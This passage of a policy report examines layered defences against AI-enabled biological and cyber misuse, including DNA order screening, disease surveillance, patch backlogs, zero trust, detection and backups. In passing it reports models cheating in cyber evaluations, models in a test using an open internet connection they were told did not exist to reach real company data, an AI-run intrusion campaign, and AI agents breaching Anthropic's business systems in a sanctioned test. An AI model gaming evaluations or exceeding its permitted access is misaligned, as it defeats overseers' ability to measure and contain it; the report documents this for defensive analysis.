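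The evidence so far concerns AI models, not attacks. AISI found that data filtering worked in open protein models, though the effect may not last. This suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The finding doesn't show how many attackers that limit would stop, and no one has run a trial of tiered access that could show this.

Another measure is to mark the output of design tools. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that places a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A DNA supplier could use the mark to tell where a design came from, which could help it sort orders. But marking depends on the toolmaker's cooperation, so the absence of a mark would not show whether a design is safe.

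### Screening of DNA orders and customers

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, so these suppliers can check what people are making. A supplier compares each order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a good reason for the order.

Companies began screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids without being legally required to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists first built a virus from chemicals. Private groups developed screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal money for life-science research. In May 2025 a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework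 for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
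- Synthesis machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will write the standards and test both the software and the suppliers with simulated suspicious orders.
- A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years, and may count against the whole institution.

Verification is the most important change. Under the old framework, suppliers vouched for themselves, and chemical engineers would give little credit to a layer that nobody else had inspected. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy also called verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

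The policy works through federal grants, so it doesn't bind buyers who use private money. A later president could also change it. Congress could fix both problems. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. A House bill introduced on 31 August was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two chambers' proposals and pass the result early in its next term.

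According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Both groups would benefit from the rule, which helps explain their support but doesn't weaken the case for it. AI companies would share the burden of preventing misuse with another industry, and careful DNA suppliers would no longer lose business to rivals that skip the checks.

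Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American standards could also spread abroad without a treaty if foreign suppliers adopt them to keep their access to the American market. She notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and warns that the industry could gain too much influence over its own regulation.

There is no public count of attacks that screening has stopped, so the evidence for how well it works has to come from tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2030 targets set by Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to suppliers that screen,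 meeting both targets would give about 72 per cent of all suppliers a working check. The targets are for shares of companies rather than orders, so the share of orders checked could be much higher if the largest suppliers all took part.

Sentinel Bio also wants disclosures to stay vague enough that nobody can easily identify the weaker suppliers. This conflicts somewhat with the chemical industry's demand that layers be auditable. A sensible compromise is for a regulator to see each company's results and publish only the overall figures.

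In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that variants designed with AI had exposed a weakness in screening software. According to ScholarPeer, the researchers then patched it. The software had been running as before, but design tools had improved. A supplier that tested its system thoroughly in 2022 and changed nothing afterwards could have had a weaker defence by 2025 without any sign of trouble.

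Process engineers have a rule of thumb for hidden faults of this kind. If a layer develops a fault λ times a year on average, and somebody tests it every *T* years and repairs whatever they find, then the share of the time it spends out of order is about

λ*T* / 2

Suppose screening software develops a serious blind spot once every five years (an invented figure). The blind spot would be present about 10 per cent of the time with a yearly test, and less than 1 per cent with a monthly test. This calculation assumes that the test finds every fault, which is optimistic when testers must imagine what new design tools will be able to do, so they need to update the tests as well as repeat them.

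### Laboratories and materials

Laboratory rules are meant to keep dangerous organisms inside the building and unauthorised people out. Biosafety measures, such as training, sealed cabinets and filtered air, guard against accidents, while biosecurity measures, such as locks, inventories and staff checks, guard against theft and misuse. A locked freezer with an accurate inventory serves both purposes.

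GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that discussions of AI have focused too much on deliberate misuse. Laboratory accidents are frequent and well documented, though they usually do less harm than an attack could. AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Most of these people mean no harm, so unlike attackers, they would probably accept help with safety.

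The documented accidents show why laboratories need safety rules. They are weaker evidence of how well particular rules work, because a laboratory that reports more accidents may simply be more honest. Many American safety rules bind only laboratories with federal funding. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends rules matched to risk for every laboratory, including "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers.

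In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) rank better enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment among their seven priorities. This may be a quicker improvement than new law, because inspectors can start next month.

### Disease surveillance

Surveillance systems are meant to detect an outbreak while it is still small. Traditionally, a doctor notices an unusual illness, a laboratory identifies it, and a health agency connects it with other cases. This takes time, and researchers at the Belfer Center warn that health systems often recognise a threat only after it has begun to spread.

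Early detection of an outbreak helps only if officials act on it in time. In a hypothetical outbreak where cases double every four days, an alarm raised 12 days sooner comes when there are one-eighth as many cases. But if officials then take 12 days to decide what to do, they lose the whole advantage.

*Deterrence by Resilience* proposes a national monitoring system with legal requirements for coverage and speed. The system would test sewage, which contains traces of disease from people who haven't seen a doctor. It would use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. This is much more suitable for an engineered pathogen than an ordinary test for one known organism, because nobody has to guess the threat in advance. A dedicated fund would pay for the system over several years and release emergency money automatically.

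COVID-19 is the main evidence on existing systems, and the Harvard team treats it as a stress test that those systems failed. The evidence for the proposed system is less complete. Sewage testing can track a known virus through a city, but it is unproven whether a national network could find an unknown one early enough to contain it. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) also recommend better early warning, based on crisis exercises.

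Surveillance is closely linked to attribution, working out whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) reports a widespread expectation that attackers would use biological weapons covertly. Governments can't punish an attack they mistake for a natural outbreak, although doctors can treat patients before the cause is known.

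### Protection and response

Protective measures limit how many people catch a disease, and medical measures limit how many of them die. Both work after the earlier layers have failed. The evidence is strongest for vaccines. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and large trials found that the leading ones prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic cases at first. More than a million people had died before the vaccines were authorised, even though development was exceptionally fast.

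Equipment that people already own can help from the first day of an outbreak. An N95 respirator must filter at least 95 per cent of test particles, but this rating measures the material, not how well the respirator fits the wearer. Cleaner indoor air requires less effort from the public, because a filter in a school's ventilation system protects pupils without their having to do anything. But it is hard to establish how many infections cleaner air prevents in ordinary buildings. RAND (2025) described its own work on such physical defences for civilians as "not precise or conclusive".

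Against a contagious disease, several mediocre measures can together be enough. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, for the average number of people whom each patient infects. An outbreak grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Suppose that *R* starts at 3, that respirators cut transmission by 30 per cent, that cleaner air cuts it by another 30 per cent, and that sick people staying at home cuts it by 40 per cent (all invented figures). If the effects are independent,

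*R* = 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.88

and the outbreak dies out, although the most effective of the three, staying at home, would by itself have brought *R* down only to 1.8. Remove any one of the three and it grows again.

The effects may not be independent, however. The people who wear respirators may be the same cautious people who stay at home, while others do neither and go on infecting each other. Low public trust could therefore cause both measures to fail, and better respirators won't fix that. Air filters have an advantage because they work for everyone in the room.

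AI could speed up parts of the response. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to defence deserves at least as much attention as the threat. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends investing in AI for surveillance, diagnosis and treatment development. Scharfman and Strahle are less hopeful about the overall balance, because software improves much faster than anyone can build factories or refit ventilation. Better AI might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test, make and deliver it.

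### Two strategies, from RAND and Harvard

In August 2026 two American institutions published plans for combining these layers. RAND's plan has nine measures in four classes, which would manage access to hazardous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying. It focuses on preventing releases at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19. Its hardest measures would take more than four years.

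RAND's most interesting proposal may be to pool warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. Behaviour that looks like noise to each of them might form a clear pattern to someone who saw it all. To illustrate how much this could help with invented figures, suppose that three organisations each independently flag half of attackers and 1 per cent of innocent customers.

| Rule for starting an investigation | Attackers investigated | Innocent people investigated, per million |
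|---|---|---|
| One organisation acts on its own flags | 50% | 10,000 |
| At least two of the three flag the same person | 50% | about 300 |
| The same rule, when an attacker uses an open-weight model on a private computer | 25% | about 300 |

Pooling cuts the false alarms by about 97 per cent without missing any more attackers. The last row is worse because the AI company has no record of the attacker, so both of the other organisations have to flag them. Real flags also wouldn't be independent, since all three organisations might flag a scientist who studies dangerous viruses. An investigator would need to clear such people quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also sees a role for its members in sharing information and supporting defensive research.

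The Belfer Center report *Deterrence by Resilience* covers much more of what happens after the release of a biological agent, with separate chapters on detection, attribution, readiness and response, and long-term resilience. Going by its contents list, these chapters take up 87 of the 120 pages from the start of the prevention chapter to the conclusion.

Two recommendations would reduce delays that better science can't remove. The first is a reserve of biotechnology companies that would let the government use their laboratories and factories in an emergency, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines promise aircraft to the military. The second is a standing network of hospitals with clinical trial contracts already in place, so that researchers could begin testing a treatment without weeks of negotiation.

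The two plans differ partly because they address different problems. RAND's plan aims to stop the very worst attacks, while Harvard's also covers natural outbreaks, accidents and the health of American industry. Harvard's list of recommendations is long and expensive, and in its summary Harvard urges governments to treat them as a whole, which gives little guidance to a government that can afford only a few. RAND's plan is narrower and easier to act on, but it leaves the public with less protection if prevention fails. CGSR found that the technologies for a robust defence are now largely available, but nobody has combined them into a working system.

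### What the layers share

Most of the societal layers pass the chemical engineers' test of independence, because they still work when a model-level safeguard is missing. Laboratory locks, sewage tests, respirators and vaccines work the same way whether an attacker used a closed model, an open one or none. DNA screening mostly does too, although better design tools can make screening harder. Watermarks and warnings from AI companies depend on which tool the attacker used, so planners shouldn't count on them when the tool might be open.

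The societal layers are not fully independent of one another. DNA suppliers and content filters share a list of dangerous organisms, and diagnostic tests and vaccine stockpiles may start from the same judgement about which organisms are dangerous. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that static lists are insufficient when novel organisms become easier to design. CSIS considered such design well beyond the best AI systems of the time, but that may no longer be true.

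NIST will maintain a single list for American screening and an algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. Harvard's proposal to judge sequences by their function would reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that everyone using the list misses the same sequence, because scientists can't always predict function. Metagenomic sequencing, respirators and clean air don't depend on a list.

A single budget cut at NIST could also weaken a societal layer and a model-level safeguard in the same year. NIST's work on DNA screening is subject to the availability of funds, and NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

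A severe pandemic may also disable the response to it by making nurses, lorry drivers and factory workers ill when everyone needs them. Harvard's team worries about dependence on China for drug ingredients, since a country facing the same outbreak might keep its supplies for itself. Unlike a contract with a factory abroad, a stockpile bought in advance passes the engineers' test because it doesn't rely on anyone working during the crisis.

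### Prevention and mitigation when harm can spread

The nuclear industry's case for putting prevention first is in one respect even stronger for contagious diseases, because a single release can reach every country and cannot be undone. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports RAND's conclusion that four of the five asymmetries it studied favour the attacker, partly because one pathogen that gets past the defences could cause a global catastrophe.

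Response has an advantage that prevention lacks, however, because it also works against natural outbreaks. An invented example shows how the balance shifts. Take the harm of an ordinary pandemic as 1. Over the next decade, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a natural pandemic and a 2 per cent chance of a deliberate one that does *s* times as much harm. A prevention programme would halve the chance of the deliberate one. A response programme would cut the harm from either by a fifth. The expected harm that each avoids is

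prevention: 0.5 × 0.02 × *s* = 0.01*s*

response: 0.2 × (0.02*s* + 0.20) = 0.004*s* + 0.04

| Harm from a deliberate pandemic, *s* | Avoided by prevention | Avoided by response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Prevention is the better choice once *s* passes about 6.7. RAND's decision to consider only events about ten times as bad as COVID-19 therefore favours prevention from the start, while Harvard's wider scope favours response. Neither scope is wrong, but a reader who overlooks this difference will think the two sets of recommendations conflict more than they do.

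The 2 per cent is the weakest number in the example because nobody knows the true figure. If it were 0.5 per cent and *s* were 10, prevention would avoid only 0.025, a quarter as much as before, while response would still avoid 0.05. Response is therefore the safer investment for a government that distrusts its own estimates, which is close to Brown and Cox's advice to choose defences by their worst result. The calculation assumes that the response still works in a disaster ten times the size of COVID-19. An overwhelmed health service might save far fewer than a fifth, and prevention would then look better again.

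Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University reaches a similar view without a calculation. According to 王, she calls DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness to prepare for the next pandemic, whether natural or deliberate.

Governments also can't wait for a first attack to learn what defences to build, the way aviation regulators learn from crashes. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, wants them to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger action. Lee (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, offers an "if-then" plan that links hazardous capabilities in biological AI tools to particular policies. This approach suits measures that officials can introduce in weeks, such as tighter limits on access to a design tool. A defence that takes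 four years to build would need a trigger capability that appears at least four years before the dangerous one, and AI developers have rarely been able to see that far ahead.

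## Layers against cyber misuse

Defenders can often improve cyber defences faster than biological ones. A software company may fix a flaw within days, and a business that loses its records can restore them from a copy. The main defences outside the AI model, roughly in the order an attacker meets them, are:

- software written with fewer flaws
- finding and patching the flaws that remain
- limits on access and separation between systems
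- detection of intruders
- backup and recovery

All of these can still work when a model-level safeguard fails, but AI puts far more strain on some of them than on others.

### What AI can do, and what people have done with it

Britain's AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete by itself 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by the time an expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of how long the length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. That change raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

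Two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at the six longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

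These simulated networks had no defenders, and the model started with access to them. AISI cautions that its results don't show how the models would perform against defended systems. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes scores harder to interpret. The results still point to growing capability, and open-weight models are following. AISI put their lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

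The best-documented case of misuse is the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to CircleID, it targeted 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work without direct human control. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic warned afterwards that groups with less experience and money might now be able to attempt attacks on this scale (Smith, 2025, Fortune). Outsiders can't check much of the account because the company is describing its own product and didn't name the victims.

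Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The newsletter The Deep View reports that the security company CrowdStrike found in August 2026 that AI had cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw to hours. CrowdStrike has an interest in alarming figures because it sells protection against such attacks, but AISI, which has no such commercial interest, also found rapid progress.

### Writing software with fewer flaws

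Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust automatically prevent most errors in which a program reads or overwrites parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't touch. Older languages such as C allow these errors, which have long caused many of the most serious security flaws.

Google reported in 2024 that memory errors made up 24 per cent of the vulnerabilities in Android, its phone software, down from 76 per cent in 2019. The share fell as its programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google didn't have to rewrite most of its old code. It found that old code tends to become safer as people discover and fix its flaws, so changing the language for new code brought most of the benefit.

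Some flaws survive for many years, however. OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in the core of the OpenBSD operating system, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenBSD's developers are known for their careful reviews, so less carefully checked software of the same age probably contains more flaws. Better programming languages will make new software safer, but most organisations will depend on older software for years.

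### Why patching limits the whole defence

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report that the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software rose by more than 1,000 per cent, to more than eleven times the previous number. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview have reported similar increases. TechBriefly (2026) says they typically found flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, ten times as many as another Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version.

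Most of these flaws were latent conditions that existed before AI revealed them. People still have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else, and release it. Users then have to install it. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that shares Mythos Preview with defenders, that progress was now limited by "how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch".

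A small calculation with invented figures shows how quickly the work piles up. Suppose that the volunteers who maintain a program receive *r* genuine reports a month and can fix *c*. If *r* is 10 and *c* is 15, they keep up. If reports rise by 1,000 per cent, to 110, the backlog grows by

*r* − *c* = 110 − 15 = 95

flaws a month. Doubling the volunteers' capacity would still leave it growing by 80. The rise can't last for ever, because a program contains a limited number of flaws, and the volunteers can deal with the most dangerous first. But for a year or two they may know about far more weaknesses than they can repair.

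By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had patched 75 of them. Some of the reports were probably only weeks old, so the share patched should have risen since. Several maintainers were so short of time that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

A patch doesn't protect anyone until they install it. Verizon's 2024 annual study of security breaches measured how long organisations took to fix flaws that the US government had listed because attackers were already using them. Half the flaws were still open after about 55 days. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if organisations had patched at a steady rate that left half open on day 55.

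| Time since the patch came out | Flaws still open | Flaws open at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 85% | 69% |
| 60 days | 47% | 47% |
| 180 days | 20% | 10% |
| 1 year | 8% | 1% |

Organisations are slow to start patching, and some hardly patch at all. This delay matters more as attacks speed up. Verizon found that widespread attacks on flaws from the same list typically appeared on the internet within five days. If attackers now need only hours, a patch that most organisations install in the second month will come too late for many of them.

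Organisations often have good reasons to delay installing a patch. A hospital has to check that an update won't stop a scanner from working, and a factory may be able to install one only when it shuts down for maintenance. Some devices never get a patch because the manufacturer has closed. Phones and web browsers get patched much faster because they update themselves, though automatic updates carry their own risk. AI could help maintainers with their backlog by writing and testing patches, but it would help less with delays like the factory's. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for research on deploying patches faster, including in critical infrastructure.

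### Giving defenders the models first

AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with about 50 partners in April 2026, and together they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic has since invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, with a focus on power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

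OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its researchers reported five exploitable bugs in part of Google's Chrome browser and more than ten in the software behind Apple's Safari. SiliconANGLE also describes a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 helped to find and that Mozilla patched two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six contestants registered to break into Firefox then withdrew. This is only one episode, but the timing suggests that the patch fixed a flaw skilled people were ready to use, which makes it more persuasive than a count of bugs.

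The counts are open to doubt. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Schneier complained in the spring that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't release in detail. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The security company VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws. Five months into the project, the ledger listed 202 fixed findings in 113 software projects, as well as findings that Anthropic had withdrawn or that duplicated others. VulnCheck therefore questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4 per cent of its findings were genuine. The ledger leaves out flaws that Anthropic hasn't disclosed yet, so 202 can't be compared directly with 10,000.

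OpenAI's Codex Security tool looks for flaws in code, writes patches and tests them, while people decide which changes to apply. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports that the tool has scanned 30,000 codebases since March 2026 and that more than 500,000 findings have been fixed. The second figure comes from an automatic check, so it may include trivial or mistaken findings.

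A head start for defenders also depends on preventing others from accessing the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a report that a small online group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cybersecurity, but a criminal group with the same access might have used it for attacks.

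The main objection to these programmes is that they help organisations that were already strong. Cloudflare and Mozilla employ people who can act on hundreds of findings, whereas a small hospital may have one technician for all its IT work. The release of a patch can even leave such a hospital worse off until it installs the patch, because attackers then know that the flaw exists and can look for computers that still have it.

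In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI accepts that cybersecurity is changing faster than most organisations can respond. It is responding by putting its models into products from security companies that many organisations already use. A small hospital could then benefit without hiring anyone, although someone would still have to install the patches and replace equipment that can't be patched. Governments that want these programmes to protect the public should pay for that work too, and should judge the results by how many computers are patched rather than how many flaws are found.

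### Assuming that somebody will get in

If organisations can't patch everything in time, some attackers will get in. "Assume breach" means designing a system as if an intruder were already inside. Companies used to rely on a strong outer defence and trust anyone within it, so an intruder who got through could go almost anywhere.

Zero trust puts the assumption into practice. In 2020 NIST defined it as granting no trust merely because of where a person or device is on the network. For example, when a nurse tries to open a patient's record from a hospital laptop, the system checks who the nurse is, whether the laptop has its updates, and whether someone in that job needs that record. It then opens only that record. If the nurse later asks for the payroll, the system checks again and refuses. A thief with the nurse's password would face the same checks and could reach only what the nurse can.

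These checks limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found yet, but they also make the hospital depend on its identity service. If every system uses the same service to approve access, an intruder who controls it may be able to get into all of them, and a fault in it may lock everyone out. Zero trust therefore still requires trusting that service, and the hospital has to guard it especially well.

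Separating systems should have a similar effect. A power company might keep the computers that run its turbines on a different network from the ones staff use for email. But it can be hard to tell whether systems are really separated. In tests that Anthropic described in July 2026, developers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a supplier's test environment had left a connection open. According to GovTech, three models used it, and one of them reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. Organisations can look for such mistakes before anyone else does, and AISI has used AI models to search its own research platform for them.

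### What the intrusion at Anthropic shows

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The test was part of a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. The agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales, staff and administration. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that they reached data including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

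The separation between Anthropic's business systems and its models may have kept Cathedral from reaching the weights, but neither company's published statements say so, and there are other explanations. Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, so it may never have tried to reach the weights. It also had little time inside. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told reporters its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off access the same day. To find out what the separation achieves, Anthropic would have to let testers start inside the business systems and try to reach a harmless file stored alongside the weights.

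Even perfect separation would not have protected all the sensitive information, because staff had discussed advanced models in messages on the exposed side. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *The Washington Post*, Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the commercial tools. Anthropic disabled those tools until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed them.

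The two companies still disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral considers the findings a warning to American companies in general. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the *Post*, thought they revealed a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. He also called the risk from connected software common. 凤凰网 notes that other companies use the same tools, so one flaw could have exposed many of them at once.

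### Detection, and an outage caused by a protective layer

Detection gives defenders a chance to act before an intruder does much damage. Programs on each computer record activity and send anything suspicious to an analyst, who can disconnect the machine. Detection matters more when attackers use open-weight models, because the first sign of an attack may be on the victim's own network. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, hopes that AI will help defenders spot unusual behaviour, but warns that too many false alarms could overwhelm the people who respond to them.

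Detection has improved a great deal. Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches, found that intruders typically went unnoticed inside a network for 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. Some of that drop comes from criminals who lock files for ransom, because they announce themselves. In 2024, 57 per cent of victims still learned about the intrusion from someone outside the organisation. Even 11 days is too slow against an intruder who finishes in an hour, so organisations increasingly need software that can isolate a computer without waiting for a person.

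Security software with deep access to a computer can cause harm even when there is no attack. CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors for intruders from deep inside the Windows operating system, where it has access to almost everything. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update that made computers crash, then crash again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some emergency call centres stopped working properly.

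The weakness dated from February, when CrowdStrike defined a type of update with 21 pieces of information but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nothing went wrong until July, when an update first needed the last piece. CrowdStrike's automatic checks missed the mismatch, and the company sent the update to everyone at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the computers one at a time, often by hand.

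Each customer had bought Falcon as an extra layer of protection, but its widespread use gave airlines, banks and hospitals that otherwise had little in common a shared cause of failure. A hospital's main computers and its spares would both have failed if both ran Falcon on Windows.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged updates and given customers more control over when they install them. If it had sent the July update to 1 per cent of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, staging leaves the other 99 per cent waiting for protection, which is a problem when attackers need only hours. A company can limit both risks by keeping the first stage short and making sure that computers can return to the previous version without a technician. An especially important service could also run part of its system on different software, though it would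 then have to maintain both.

### Backup and recovery

NIST treats recovery as part of system design. Volume 2 of its Special Publication 800-160, last revised in 2021, explains how to build systems that keep working during an attack. It assumes that a capable attacker may get in and remain unnoticed, and it gives designers four goals: to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks.

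| Goal | Meaning | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Stay prepared for trouble | Staff practise working without computers |
| Withstand | Keep essential functions going | Emergency doctors switch to paper records |
| Recover | Restore functions during and after the attack | Technicians rebuild the patient records first |
| Adapt | Change the system as threats and technology change | Managers replace the software that let the intruder in |

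NIST's goals closely resemble the functions that writers on AI resilience use, except that NIST has "anticipate" where they have "resist". NIST also lists 14 techniques. Nuclear designers would recognise several of them, such as redundancy, diversity and dividing a system into separate segments. They would find deception and unpredictability strange, but NIST includes these because human attackers, unlike mechanical faults, can be misled.

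Backups work only if the attack doesn't reach them. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94 per cent of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had targeted their backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. Sophos sells security products, but the result fits the chemical engineers' rule that layers of protection should be independent of each other. A backup on the same network as the original data, protected by the same passwords, adds little as a separate layer.

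In June 2017, malicious software destroyed the data on most of the shipping company Maersk's computers. Maersk had about 150 servers holding the records of who could use its network. Each kept a copy of the others' data, which protected Maersk against the loss of any one server, but the software wiped nearly all of them at once. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. From that copy and other backups, staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Organisations can avoid relying on this kind of luck by deliberately keeping an offline copy.

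### How cyber harm differs from biological harm

Cyberattacks happen every day, so defenders can find out what works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large company suffers 40 successful intrusions a year, introduces a new login system, and then suffers 20. A drop of that size would be unlikely to occur by chance. Biological defenders can't learn this way. If a country has had no biological attack for *n* years, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about

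3 / *n*

a year. Twenty quiet years are therefore compatible with an average of one attack every seven years, and they don't show whether any particular defence made a difference.

Frequent small incidents give cyber defenders good evidence, but mainly about incidents of the same kind. A company that stops most ordinary criminals doesn't learn from this how it would do against a government, or against a model that comes out next year. The largest cyberattacks are rare, so people planning for them are not much better off than their colleagues in biology.

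Cyber defenders can also undo much of the harm. Maersk was running again within weeks, whereas deaths in an outbreak are irreversible. The ability to recover strengthens the case for spending on recovery as well as prevention, particularly as AI makes it harder to patch everything in time. Backups do not help with stolen information, though, because leaked medical records, like published model weights, cannot be recalled.

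A cyberattack that delays hospital care can cause harm that restoring backups can't undo. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. Two of the main hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, and the health service appealed for blood donors because staff couldn't match blood types as quickly as usual. One of the trusts later concluded that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Synnovis could rebuild its computers, but protecting this patient would have required a second laboratory able to take over the tests at once.

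A cyberattack in Ukraine in December 2015 left about 225,000 customers without electricity, but the companies restored it within hours because engineers could drive to the substations and operate the switches by hand. A grid without manual controls might not recover so quickly. Recovery would take even longer if an attack destroyed several large transformers, which are often made to order and can take two years or more to arrive. A backup of the control software wouldn't help much in that case. A long blackout would also stop water pumps and, once fuel ran out, hospital generators.

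For such systems, the nuclear engineers' preference for prevention still makes sense. An online shop can accept an occasional successful attack if it restores its systems well, but a power company needs to keep attackers away from anything they could physically break. It should also have spare transformers and staff who know how to run the grid by hand.

### Can biology borrow "assume breach"?

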